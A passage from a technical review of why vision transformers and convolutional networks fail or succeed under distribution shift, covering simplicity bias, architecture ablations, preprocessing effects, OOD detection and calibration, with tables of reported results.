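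An ensemble averages the answers of several networks. On data with many equally simple features, ensembles of ten raised accuracy by about 20 points, because networks with different starting weights used different features and made different mistakes. On data with one simple but noisy feature, every network relied on that feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75% accuracy.

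The other, adversarial training, raised three convolutional networks' accuracy under attack on MNIST-CIFAR from about zero to at least 98%, but the networks still did not use the photographs. Networks can therefore become far more robust to attacks without becoming less biased towards simple features.

Teney and colleagues found a method that does change which features networks use. They train many classifiers side by side and penalise pairs that respond to the same parts of the input. A classifier's gradient with respect to its input shows which changes would affect its answer most. The training objective is

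total loss = sum of the classification losses + λ × sum over pairs of (gradient of classifier i · gradient of classifier j)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since one classifier will usually take the simplest feature, the others have to find something else. On the four-block pictures, the researchers report the best classifier for each block.

| Informative block at test time | Ordinary training, best of 32 (%) | Diverse training, best of 96 (%) | Trained with only this block informative (%) |
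| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digit | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| SVHN house number | 50.0 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 51.2 | 71.7 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.1 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

This is strong evidence for the causal claim on artificial data, because the networks were able to use the features they had ignored, and those features still predicted the label when the digit did not.

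The gains on natural pictures are much smaller. In one test, networks had to recognise activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on pictures of climbing on rock. The best of 64 classifiers scored 67.1% with diverse training and 64.9% without it, while training with either of two existing penalties that don't push classifiers apart gave 67.0%. On PACS, which tests a network on a visual style absent from its training pictures, the best classifier improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. The activity classifiers all used the features of a frozen ResNet-50, which may have limited the patterns they could learn. Even so, these results give little reason to think that simplicity bias in the classifier causes most of the errors on natural pictures.

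If a bird's shape and a blue sky both predict "bird" in every training picture, it's impossible to tell from the pictures which one the label refers to. Diverse training produces candidate classifiers that rely on different features, but choosing the best one requires information about the shifted data.

In the later paper *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the bias through the activation function, which they represented as a curve with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to raise validation accuracy. On four ordinary image datasets, the learned curves gave almost no improvement over ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended very close to GELU, the smoother function that many transformers and ConvNeXt already use. The usual bias therefore seems close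 to ideal for ordinary image classification, at least in the small fully connected networks they tested.

On ten-class MNIST-CIFAR pictures, which pair a digit with a photograph, the ReLU network ignored the photographs and scored about 10%, no better than chance, when only the photographs were informative. An activation function tuned for the photographs made the network use them more, but it was still less accurate than a network trained on pictures in which only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, it went back to relying mainly on the digit. Teney and colleagues do not present the tuned activation function as a remedy for distribution shift.

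Vasudeva and colleagues use a small model to identify the features that the full network should rely on less. They first train the small model on the task, then train the full network with a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two models' answers, given the label. The penalty is zero if, among pictures with the same label, the small model's answer does not help predict the full network's. Without conditioning on the label, the penalty would discourage the full network from being right when the small model is also right.

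| Test | Ordinary training (%) | With the penalty (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colored-MNIST, link between colour and label reversed | 16.4 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| Camelyon17, tumour detection in a new hospital | 66.5 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet-A, nine broad classes | 32.6 | 35.5 |

The best possible score on Colored-MNIST is 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The penalty lowers accuracy on familiar data, and on Waterbirds the average fell from 97.3% to 88.6%.

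Vasudeva and colleagues say their method is not very effective on CelebA, which they attribute to hair colour and gender being about equally simple. It trails two rival methods there, but it improves on ordinary training by 28 points, more than twice its gain on Waterbirds. The penalty probably works against whatever feature the small model relies on, whether or not that feature is simpler than the core one, so the method's success is weaker evidence about simplicity than it first appears.

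Their ImageNet-9 experiment, on a ResNet-18, shows that reducing reliance on an easy cue doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. The penalty raised the network's shape bias from 31.0% to 40.2%. A rival method, which gives extra weight to training images that a first network gets wrong, raised it almost as much, to 39.9%. But accuracy on ImageNet-A rose about three points with the penalty and fell about two with the rival method. Both changes are close to the variation between training runs.

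None of these remedies has been compared on vision transformers and convolutional networks. The image experiments by Shah, Teney, Vasudeva and their colleagues used no transformers. Vasudeva and colleagues did apply their penalty to transformers for text, and worst-group accuracy on one dataset of online comments rose from 57.4% to 74.8%. The CLIP study covers both families but adjusts each differently, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. Last-layer retraining and background swapping have helped both families, but they work by adding data in which the spurious correlation is weaker or absent.

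### What a bias shared by both families can explain

A shared bias can explain why a ViT and a ConvNeXt both fail when a simple spurious feature stops predicting the label, but not, by itself, why one fails more often than the other. In the formula, two networks with the same u, q and r have the same accuracy after the shift.

The networks may still differ in r, which depends on how well each recognises the complex feature. Suppose a transformer and a convolutional network both rely on the background for 30% of pictures, and the background gives the right answer half the time after the shift. For the other 70% they use the object, which the transformer recognises 90% of the time and the convolutional network 80%.

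transformer: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 78%

convolutional network: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 71%

The transformer is seven points more accurate, although the two networks have exactly the same bias. Better pre-training could give either network such a lead. If both networks classified every picture by its background, as nearly all of Pinto and colleagues' networks classified by the digit, both would score 50% and their accuracy would not reveal the difference in object recognition.

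Simplicity bias could contribute to the difference in accuracy between the families under distribution shift if one family relied on simple features more often, or if different features were simple for each. For example, a patch in a fixed position may be an easier cue for a ViT than for a convolutional network. To show that this happens on natural images, researchers would have to measure how much each network relies on a particular feature, reduce that reliance by the same method in both families, and check whether the accuracy gap shrinks.

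## Whether self-attention is what makes transformers robust

Transformers often scored higher than convolutional networks in early tests on changed pictures, and many of the researchers who ran those tests credited self-attention. The digit test later showed that self-attention is not enough to keep a network from relying on an easy cue, but it could still be necessary for high accuracy on corrupted, repainted or sketched pictures. This is hard to test because a transformer differs from a ResNet in many other ways and is usually trained with a different recipe.

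### The early case for transformers

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet pictures. With half of the patches hidden, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, classified 0.1% correctly. The larger DeiT-B scored 37% with 90% of the picture hidden. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which can adjust to the content of a picture, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere. In DeiT-B's later layers, the attention heads concentrated on the patches that were still visible.

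The difference in training is a competing explanation. DeiT's standard recipe erases rectangles from the training images and pastes in pieces of others, so DeiT had trained on incomplete objects. The ResNet-50 had trained without such augmentation. The black squares also lined up with DeiT's patch grid, so they left the remaining patches intact, while a ResNet's filters run across the edges of the squares.

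The same study's results on ImageNet-C depended heavily on augmentation. Networks are usually scored by mean corruption error, which measures their errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Lower scores are better. DeiT-S scored 54.6, compared with 65.3 for a ResNet-50 with strong augmentation and 76.7 for one without it. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on repainted pictures without augmentation, its error rose to 84.0. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 77.3, so the transformer no longer had the lower error.

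Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, removed pre-training data as a confound by comparing ViT with BiT, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-C, ViT-L/16 had an error of 45.5 and BiT-R101×3 had 58.3. The training recipes still differed, because ViT used the Adam optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), while BiT used SGD without dropout.

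Paul and Chen's best-known figure comes from ImageNet-A, where ViT-L/16 scored 28.1%. They describe this as 4.3 times the accuracy of BiT-R101×3, a somewhat larger network. But the differences listed in their appendix imply that BiT-R101×3 scored 10.4%, which would make the ratio 2.7. The much smaller BiT-R101×1 has an implied score of 6.4%, which gives a ratio close to 4.3. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) repeats the factor of 4.3 and credits it largely to the shape bias of self-attention, although it also criticises early studies for comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

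Two other results in the study are less favourable to transformers than its title suggests. When the researchers masked half of each picture with squares, ViT-L/16 scored 60.4% and BiT-R101×3 scored 52%. The masks differ from those in the patch experiment, but the result shows that a large pre-trained convolutional network's accuracy does not always collapse when half of the picture is missing. On ImageNet-9, ViT-L/16 had higher accuracy than BiT but also a larger background gap (6.8 points versus 4.6).

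Pre-training also had a large effect. Pre-training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k, rather than training it on ImageNet-1k alone, raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R. Without the larger dataset, the smaller ViT-S/16 scored 26.1% on ImageNet-R, barely above ResNet-50's 25.3%. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network with added attention-type blocks, reached 32.7% with fewer weights than either. Paul and Chen see this result as support for attention, but EfficientNetV2 also differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways.

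### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

Bai and colleagues object that earlier studies compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, which has more than three times as many weights, and trained the two on different data for different lengths of time. To make the comparison fair, they trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size, on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs each. Ordinary accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8% and 76.9%.

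The ResNet matched DeiT-S in adversarial robustness once it used GELU, but DeiT-S still had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, leading by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing how they trained each network.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
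| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeiT-S as teacher | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S with ResNet-50 as teacher | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best recipe for ResNet-50 kept SGD and added two augmentations, RandAugment and MixUp (which blends pairs of pictures). DeiT-S still led by 5.9, 4.3 and 2.2 points on the three tests, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the training recipe is not the key to the gap. This understates the effect of the better recipe, which closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two tests. ImageNet-A also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because its makers selected pictures that a ResNet-50 gets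 wrong.

In another of their tests, the training recipe accounted for the whole gap. An attacker pasted textured patches over up to 10% of each picture, and accuracy fell to 47.7% for DeiT-S and 19.7% for ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment and CutMix scored 52.4%. Such augmentation may well explain part of the gap on blacked-out patches too.

The case for architecture rests on three further experiments. In the first, each network was trained on the other's outputs, but DeiT-S stayed robust and the ResNet did not become as robust. The second tested a hybrid that fed the output of a ResNet-18 into a small transformer. With the same training recipe and slightly fewer weights, the hybrid scored 1.1 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, though it remained below DeiT-S.

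In the third, Bai and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has twice as many weights and about the same accuracy on ordinary images. DeiT-S led by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C, 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet and only 1.6 on ImageNet-A.

These experiments are good evidence that something in the transformer's design helps, but they don't show that it is self-attention. A transformer block also contains a two-layer network and has fewer normalisation and activation layers than a ResNet block, and DeiT-S splits the image into 16×16-pixel patches. Bai and colleagues credit "self-attention-like architectures", but they always added or removed these features together.

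### A convolutional network with the transformer's other parts

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, examined elements of the transformer's design separately. They trained all their small models with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe, so that recipe differences could not explain the results. They started with four variants of ResNet in which the main filters each process a single feature map, as in ConvNeXt. All four needed about as much computation as DeiT-S and nearly matched its accuracy without distribution shift.

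These variants already did about as well as DeiT-S on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but they did worse on the other two tests. They scored between 10.6% and 12.9% on Stylized-ImageNet (16.2% for DeiT-S) and between 47.7 and 50.1 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better (42.8 for DeiT-S). Wang and colleagues then borrowed three features from transformers, none of which involves attention.

**Large patches at the input.** A ResNet normally starts with a 7×7 filter and a pooling layer, which together shrink the image by a factor of four in each direction. Wang and colleagues replaced both with a single layer that cuts the image into separate patches, as ViT does. Results for one variant, ResNet-Inverted-DW, were as follows.

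| Input layer | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet input | 80.0 | 10.8 | 47.7 |
| 4-pixel patches | 80.2 | 11.2 | 48.8 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 14.8 | 45.4 |
| 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 17.2 | 42.5 |

With 16-pixel patches, accuracy rose by 6.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet and fell by 2.1 points on ordinary images. This change alone let the network beat DeiT-S on all four tests on altered images. Patches of 4 pixels, the size Swin and ConvNeXt use, made little difference.

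Part of the benefit may come from shrinking the image early rather than from the patches themselves. Wang and colleagues also tried four small filters in a row, which shrink the image as much as the patches do. This version kept a standard accuracy of 79.9% and still reached 16.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, but its ImageNet-C error fell only to 46.2.

The researchers enlarged the main filters from 3×3 to as large as 13×13 to imitate the long reach of self-attention. Robustness generally improved with filter size but levelled off at the largest sizes. Since each filter reads only one feature map, the larger filters added little computation for most variants.

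An ordinary ResNet block has three activation layers and three normalisation layers, and Wang and colleagues kept one of each. Which activation they kept mattered a great deal. In one variant, the wrong choice lowered ordinary accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%, while a better one raised it slightly to 80.1%.

### How much each change contributes

The published combinations of changes to another variant, ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, show how the changes interact. "Large filters" means 11×11, and "fewer layers" means one normalisation layer and one activation per block.

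| Changes | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| Fewer layers | 80.5 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| Patches and large filters | 78.0 | 17.2 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 31.2 |
| Patches and fewer layers | 79.1 | 18.6 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 33.8 |
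| Large filters and fewer layers | 81.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| All three | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| For comparison: DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

Patches help most on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet, and fewer layers help most on ImageNet-R. The large filters are the closest substitute for self-attention's reach, but they add the least once the other two changes are in place. Across the four variants, adding them last raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by 1.3 to 2.4 points, while on the other three tests the effect ranged from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. A long reach may therefore help a network recognise repainted shapes but hardly help it cope with noise or blur.

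With all three changes, Wang and colleagues call the networks Robust-ResNets (one variant uses 7×7 filters because larger ones made its training unstable). All four beat DeiT-S on all four tests:

- 18.6% to 20.2% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 16.2%;
- an error of 40.9 to 42.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 42.8 (lower is better);
- 45.9% to 48.7% on ImageNet-R, compared with 41.9%;
- 32.8% to 35.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 29.1%.

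Their ordinary accuracy was between 79.0% and 79.9%, close to DeiT-S's 79.8%. The standard deviation of the scores over three training runs was at most 0.6 points, so only the smallest leads on ImageNet-C could be due to chance.

Self-attention is therefore not necessary for the level of robustness that DeiT-S reaches on these tests. It might still make a transformer more robust, while a convolutional network gains as much from something else.

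ImageNet-A is a partial exception, which Wang and colleagues report only in an appendix. DeiT-S scored 19.9% on it and the Robust-ResNets between 11.8% and 14.0%. When the researchers enlarged the test images from 224 to 320 pixels, DeiT-S rose to 23.6% and the best Robust-ResNet to 22.3%. They suspect that objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small. Large patches can't fully explain the lower scores, since DeiT-S uses patches of the same size. The Robust-ResNets may also share some of ResNet-50's weaknesses. Attention isn't necessary for a good score on ImageNet-A either, since ConvNeXt-T reached 24.2% without it.

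The fully controlled comparison covers only small models trained on ImageNet-1k. Wang and colleagues also built four versions the size of DeiT-B, three of which beat DeiT-B on all four tests. But they trained these larger networks with ConvNeXt's recipe, so the architecture was no longer the only difference. They did not test whether the result holds after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, where Paul and Chen had found the transformers' largest leads.

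Other studies also link large filters to robustness. *The Counterattack of CNNs in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that robustness rose steadily as filters grew to 15×15 in convolutional networks pre-trained without labels. The version with 3×3 filters was already more robust than Swin-T, so large filters can't account for all of the convolutional networks' lead over it. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) finds that the robustness of large-filter networks is comparable to or better than ViT's on six ImageNet test sets.

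### Why large patches might help

Noise offers the simplest explanation. If a filter averages k × k pixels and each pixel has independent noise of variance σ², then

variance of the noise in the average = σ² / k²

Averaging the pixels in a 4×4 patch divides the noise variance by 16, and averaging those in a 16×16 patch divides it by 256. A trained filter doesn't simply average its pixels, but *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) proves that the noise shrinks at a similar rate for any filter that sufficiently suppresses fine detail.

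They also tested 1,174 pre-trained networks on pictures with added noise and concluded that larger patches make ViTs more robust. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured robustness by how many places a network moved up the accuracy ranking after they added noise. The table shows three ViT-B models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

| Patch size | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, noisy (%) | Loss (points) | Places gained in the ranking |
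| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 pixels | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | 327 |

The model with the largest patches rose the most places in the ranking, but it lost the most accuracy and was the least accurate on noisy images. It started much lower, so it had more room to rise.

The controlled experiments in the same study are more convincing. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with input filters of different sizes on five datasets, and larger filters gave higher accuracy on noisy pictures. Replacing the max-pooling layer near the input with average pooling also helped on all five. On a set of aircraft pictures, it raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 43.1%. Max pooling keeps the highest value in each window, and noise tends to push that value up, whereas averaging lets positive and negative errors partly cancel.

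Wang and colleagues' patch layer also removes the max pooling, but that can't be the main reason it succeeds, because the version with 4-pixel patches lacked max pooling too and hardly improved. Noise reduction doesn't obviously explain the large gain on repainted pictures either. One possible explanation is that a coarse input layer discards fine texture and makes the network rely more on shape, but none of these experiments tests this.

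### Copying a transformer's answers or its attention

If self-attention produced robust features, a convolutional network might acquire them by distillation, in which it is trained to imitate a transformer. Bai and colleagues found little sign of this. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an ordinary ResNet variant gained almost nothing from DeiT-S as a teacher. The Robust-ResNets outperformed DeiT-S after distillation, but they had already outperformed it without distillation.

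*Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) reports that student networks with small filters gained more robustness from modern convolutional teachers than from transformers. ResNet-50s taught by Swin-T or ViT-S lost accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. A teacher's robustness therefore does not reliably predict what a student will learn from it.

A student transformer can learn to copy its teacher's attention. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, used a single pre-trained teacher to train two groups of small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes. The first group started from the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned. The second started from random weights and learned to reproduce the teacher's attention weights while also learning the labels. By a standard measure of divergence, the second group's attention ended up 97 times closer to the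 teacher's than the first group's was.

These near-perfect copies were still less robust than the fine-tuned networks, where robustness means accuracy on changed pictures divided by ordinary accuracy. Much of the difference came from stopping the copies' training early. After the full training schedule, the difference fell below the study's preset threshold in two of three runs, although the attention patterns had hardly changed. Ponnock also added a penalty that made different patches attend to different parts of the picture. The penalty moved the attention patterns by half the distance between the two groups but had no detectable effect on robustness.

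In these small networks, robustness seems to depend more on what the patches' vectors contain than on which patches attend to which. Every student used self-attention, so the experiment can't show what would happen without it. But it weakens arguments that infer robustness from attention maps, such as the argument based on DeiT-B's focus on visible patches.

### Differences among transformers

If self-attention alone determined a network's robustness, transformers of similar size and training should be about equally robust. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 transformer designs on eight datasets, drawing 1,000 designs from each of three size ranges. The designs varied in depth, number of attention heads, size of the two-layer networks and embedding width (the length of each patch's vector).

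| Size range | Spread in ordinary accuracy (points) | Average spread in OOD accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 1.06 | 3.81 |
| Small | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Base | 0.56 | 2.74 |

The spread between the best and worst transformer designs reached 11.85 points for one kind of shift, and on corrupted pictures it grew as the corruption became more severe. Differences within the transformer family can therefore be as large as many of the reported differences between families.

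Ordinary accuracy only weakly predicted which designs would do well under distribution shift, and the designs with the best ordinary accuracy for their size were generally not the best under shift. This is partly because the designs had similar ordinary accuracy, and small random differences can easily reorder networks that are within a point or two of each other. Ordinary accuracy may be more informative across networks that differ by ten points.

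Embedding width had the strongest link to OOD accuracy, and the number of attention heads had almost none. Ho and colleagues measured these links with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the other design choices held roughly constant, the correlation for width was 0.65 among the small designs. Across the whole benchmark, the correlation was 0.19 for depth, 0.09 for the relative size of the two-layer networks and 0.07 for the number of attention heads.

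To save computation, the study trained one large network for each size range and extracted the 1,000 designs from these networks, so designs from the same network share weights. Some of the differences between designs may reflect how well the shared weights suit each one. To check the result, Ho and colleagues trained several versions of ViT-B/32 separately on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet-R.

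| Change to ViT-B/32 | Weights (millions) | ImageNet-R (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5 | 41.6 |
| Embedding width from 768 to 840 | 98.6 | 48.3 |
| Attention heads from 12 to 128 | 87.5 | 43.5 |
| Larger two-layer networks | 101.7 | 42.6 |
| Depth from 12 to 16 blocks | 115.9 | 37.8 |

The wider network gained 6.7 points, while the deeper one lost 3.8 despite having more weights, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit of width. But a gain that large from vectors only 9% longer is surprising, especially since ViT-L/32, with a width of 1,024, scored 44.3%. The table gives one score per design, so variation between training runs could explain part of the gain.

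## Whether either family wins under distribution shift

A convolutional network with the right design can match a small transformer's robustness, as Wang and colleagues showed, and two transformers can differ from each other as much as the families do. Anyone choosing a network still needs to know which family does better in its current form. Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, but they don't define what would count as one. A strict definition would require the winning family to lead

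- on different kinds of shift, from newly collected photographs to sketches;
- on different measures, including how far its confidence can be trusted;
- at every model size;
- after every kind of pre-training.

A family that fails this test may still be the better choice for a particular job.

### Accuracy on four shifted test sets

Pinto and colleagues tested their thirteen networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

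| Network | ImageNet-1k (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R50×1 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 11.0 | 62.7 | 27.3 |
| BiT-R50×3 | 77.9 | 46.4 | 24.1 | 66.4 | 33.5 |
| BiT-R101×1 | 75.9 | 41.7 | 16.3 | 64.6 | 28.7 |
| BiT-R101×3 | 78.2 | 47.0 | 27.1 | 66.4 | 34.2 |
| BiT-R152×2 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 66.8 | 35.7 |
| BiT-R152×4 | 78.2 | 47.6 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 35.1 |
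| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 75.4 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 66.3 | 18.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 74.3 | 46.0 |
| Swin-B | 84.7 | 59.6 | 49.7 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Swin-L | 85.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 48.9 |

ConvNeXt-XL has the highest accuracy on all four shifted sets, but the study includes no Swin of that size. ConvNeXt-L (196 million weights) beats Swin-L (195 million) by 0.3 points on ImageNet-R, 0.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, but Swin-L leads by 1.3 on ImageNet-A. The lead on ImageNet-V2 amounts to 12 of its 10,000 pictures.

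The base-size networks are less evenly matched. ConvNeXt-B beats Swin-B on all four sets, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and beats ViT-B/16 by 9 to 30 points. But ViT-B/16's scores are weak evidence about transformers as a family, since Swin-B is the same size and scores 27 points higher on sketches. Scores also depend on how a particular set of weights was trained. Paul and Chen measured 28.1% on ImageNet-A for a ViT-L/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, well below the 47.1% here for a network with the same architecture and pre-training set.

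Pinto and colleagues found only three suitable networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Among these, ConvNeXt-B again beat Swin-B on all four sets, by 1.4 to 5.7 points. Adding ImageNet-21k pre-training made a bigger difference than the choice between these two networks, raising each network's accuracy by 10 to 17 points on every set except ImageNet-V2, where the gain was 2 or 3 points.

ConvNeXt has a small but fairly steady accuracy lead over Swin on these datasets, but the lead disappears at the large model size. It also doesn't extend to every kind of shift. On Waterbirds, Ghosal and Li found that the larger transformers beat ConvNeXt-B after ImageNet-21k pre-training.

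ConvNeXt-B has less than a tenth as many weights as BiT-R152×4 and beats it on all four sets. Pinto and colleagues give this as another reason not to match networks by number of weights. They also tried two more elaborate complexity measures, but neither could rank networks from different families. For Swin-B, one of these measures was 0.04 with ImageNet-21k pre-training and −315 without it, while ConvNeXt-B's value hardly changed.

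The objection is weaker for ConvNeXt and Swin, because they also match in computation. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) lists five such pairs. The base versions, for example, both need 15.4 billion operations per image.

### Preprocessing and picture size

Pinto and colleagues resized every picture to 256×256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224×224 before a network classified it. The software library that supplied the networks comes with different recommended settings for each one, so Pinto and colleagues repeated the tests with those settings.

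ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin hardly changed, but BiT improved a lot. On ImageNet-A, BiT-R50×1 rose from 11.0% to 26.9%. (The paper's text gives 38.98%, which its table lists as the network's accuracy on ImageNet-R.) BiT-R152×4 rose from 30.8% to 58.5%, almost level with Swin-L. ViT-L/16 had led BiT-R152×4 by 16 points under the standard procedure but now trailed it by 12.

These gains are partly specific to ImageNet-A. Its images were selected because ResNets misclassified them, and BiT is a ResNet. Pinto and colleagues argue that a change in preprocessing is enough to weaken the effect of this selection. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, BiT-R50×1 became slightly less accurate.

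Larger pictures also change the comparison between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Each cell gives ConvNeXt-L's accuracy first.

| Setting | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard preprocessing | 64.6 / 64.2 | 58.2 / 59.5 | 76.8 / 76.7 | 50.1 / 48.9 |
| Recommended preprocessing | 64.6 / 64.4 | 58.2 / 59.0 | 76.8 / 76.5 | 50.1 / 49.1 |
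| Versions fine-tuned on 384×384 pictures | 66.1 / 66.4 | 66.5 / 67.9 | 78.0 / 77.5 | 51.7 / 50.3 |

With 384-pixel images, Swin-L takes the lead on ImageNet-R, so each network leads on two sets. The larger images help ViT-L/16 most, raising its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 46.4% to 63.1%. A difference of a point or two between families is therefore much smaller than the effect of the image size used for evaluation, which many papers mention only in passing.

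### Detecting unknown objects

The family that generalises better should also lead on measures other than accuracy, such as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Pinto and colleagues tested this on the 2,000 images in ImageNet-O and 10,000 ordinary images. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen unknown object a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50%.

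ViT-L/16 scored 90.6% and ConvNeXt-XL 90.0%. ConvNeXt-L beat Swin-L (89.1% against 87.8%), and ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B (85.7% against 83.7%). When trained only on ImageNet-1k, however, Swin-B beat ConvNeXt-B (64.0% against 62.6%). Both base-size networks scored about 20 points lower without pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection, a far bigger difference than either gap between them. The drop may be partly because the ImageNet-O pictures come from that collection.

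Earlier studies reported a large advantage for transformers on ImageNet-O because they used AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that show unknown objects, and it depends on how many pictures of each kind are in the test. If a test has 2,000 pictures of unknown objects and 10,000 of known ones, a detector that flags 80% of the unknown and 20% of the known flags 1,600 pictures correctly and 2,000 wrongly, so its precision is 44%. If the unknown pictures are copied until there are 10,000 of them, the same detector flags 8,000 correctly, and its precision rises to 80%. AUROC depends only on the rates at which the detector flags unknown and known objects, so it stays the same.

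| Measure | BiT-R50×1 (%) | ViT-L/16 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 65.2 | 90.6 |
| AUPR for finding unknown objects | 23.3 | 64.6 |
| The same, with equal numbers of both kinds | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| AUPR for finding known objects | 90.2 | 97.9 |

The gap between these two networks is 41 points by one version of AUPR, 8 by another, and 25 by AUROC. The AUROC gap is still large, but the transformer is much bigger than the BiT, which is the smallest of the BiT models.

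### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it assigns a probability of 80% to its answers, about 80% of them should be right. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pictures in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

On ordinary pictures, Pinto and colleagues found the lowest errors in the two ViTs (1.4% and 1.8%), followed by the ConvNeXts (2.3% to 2.9%) and the Swins (5.5% and 8.4%). But a Swin had the lowest error on three of the four shifted sets, and ConvNeXt-B had the lowest on the fourth, ImageNet-V2.

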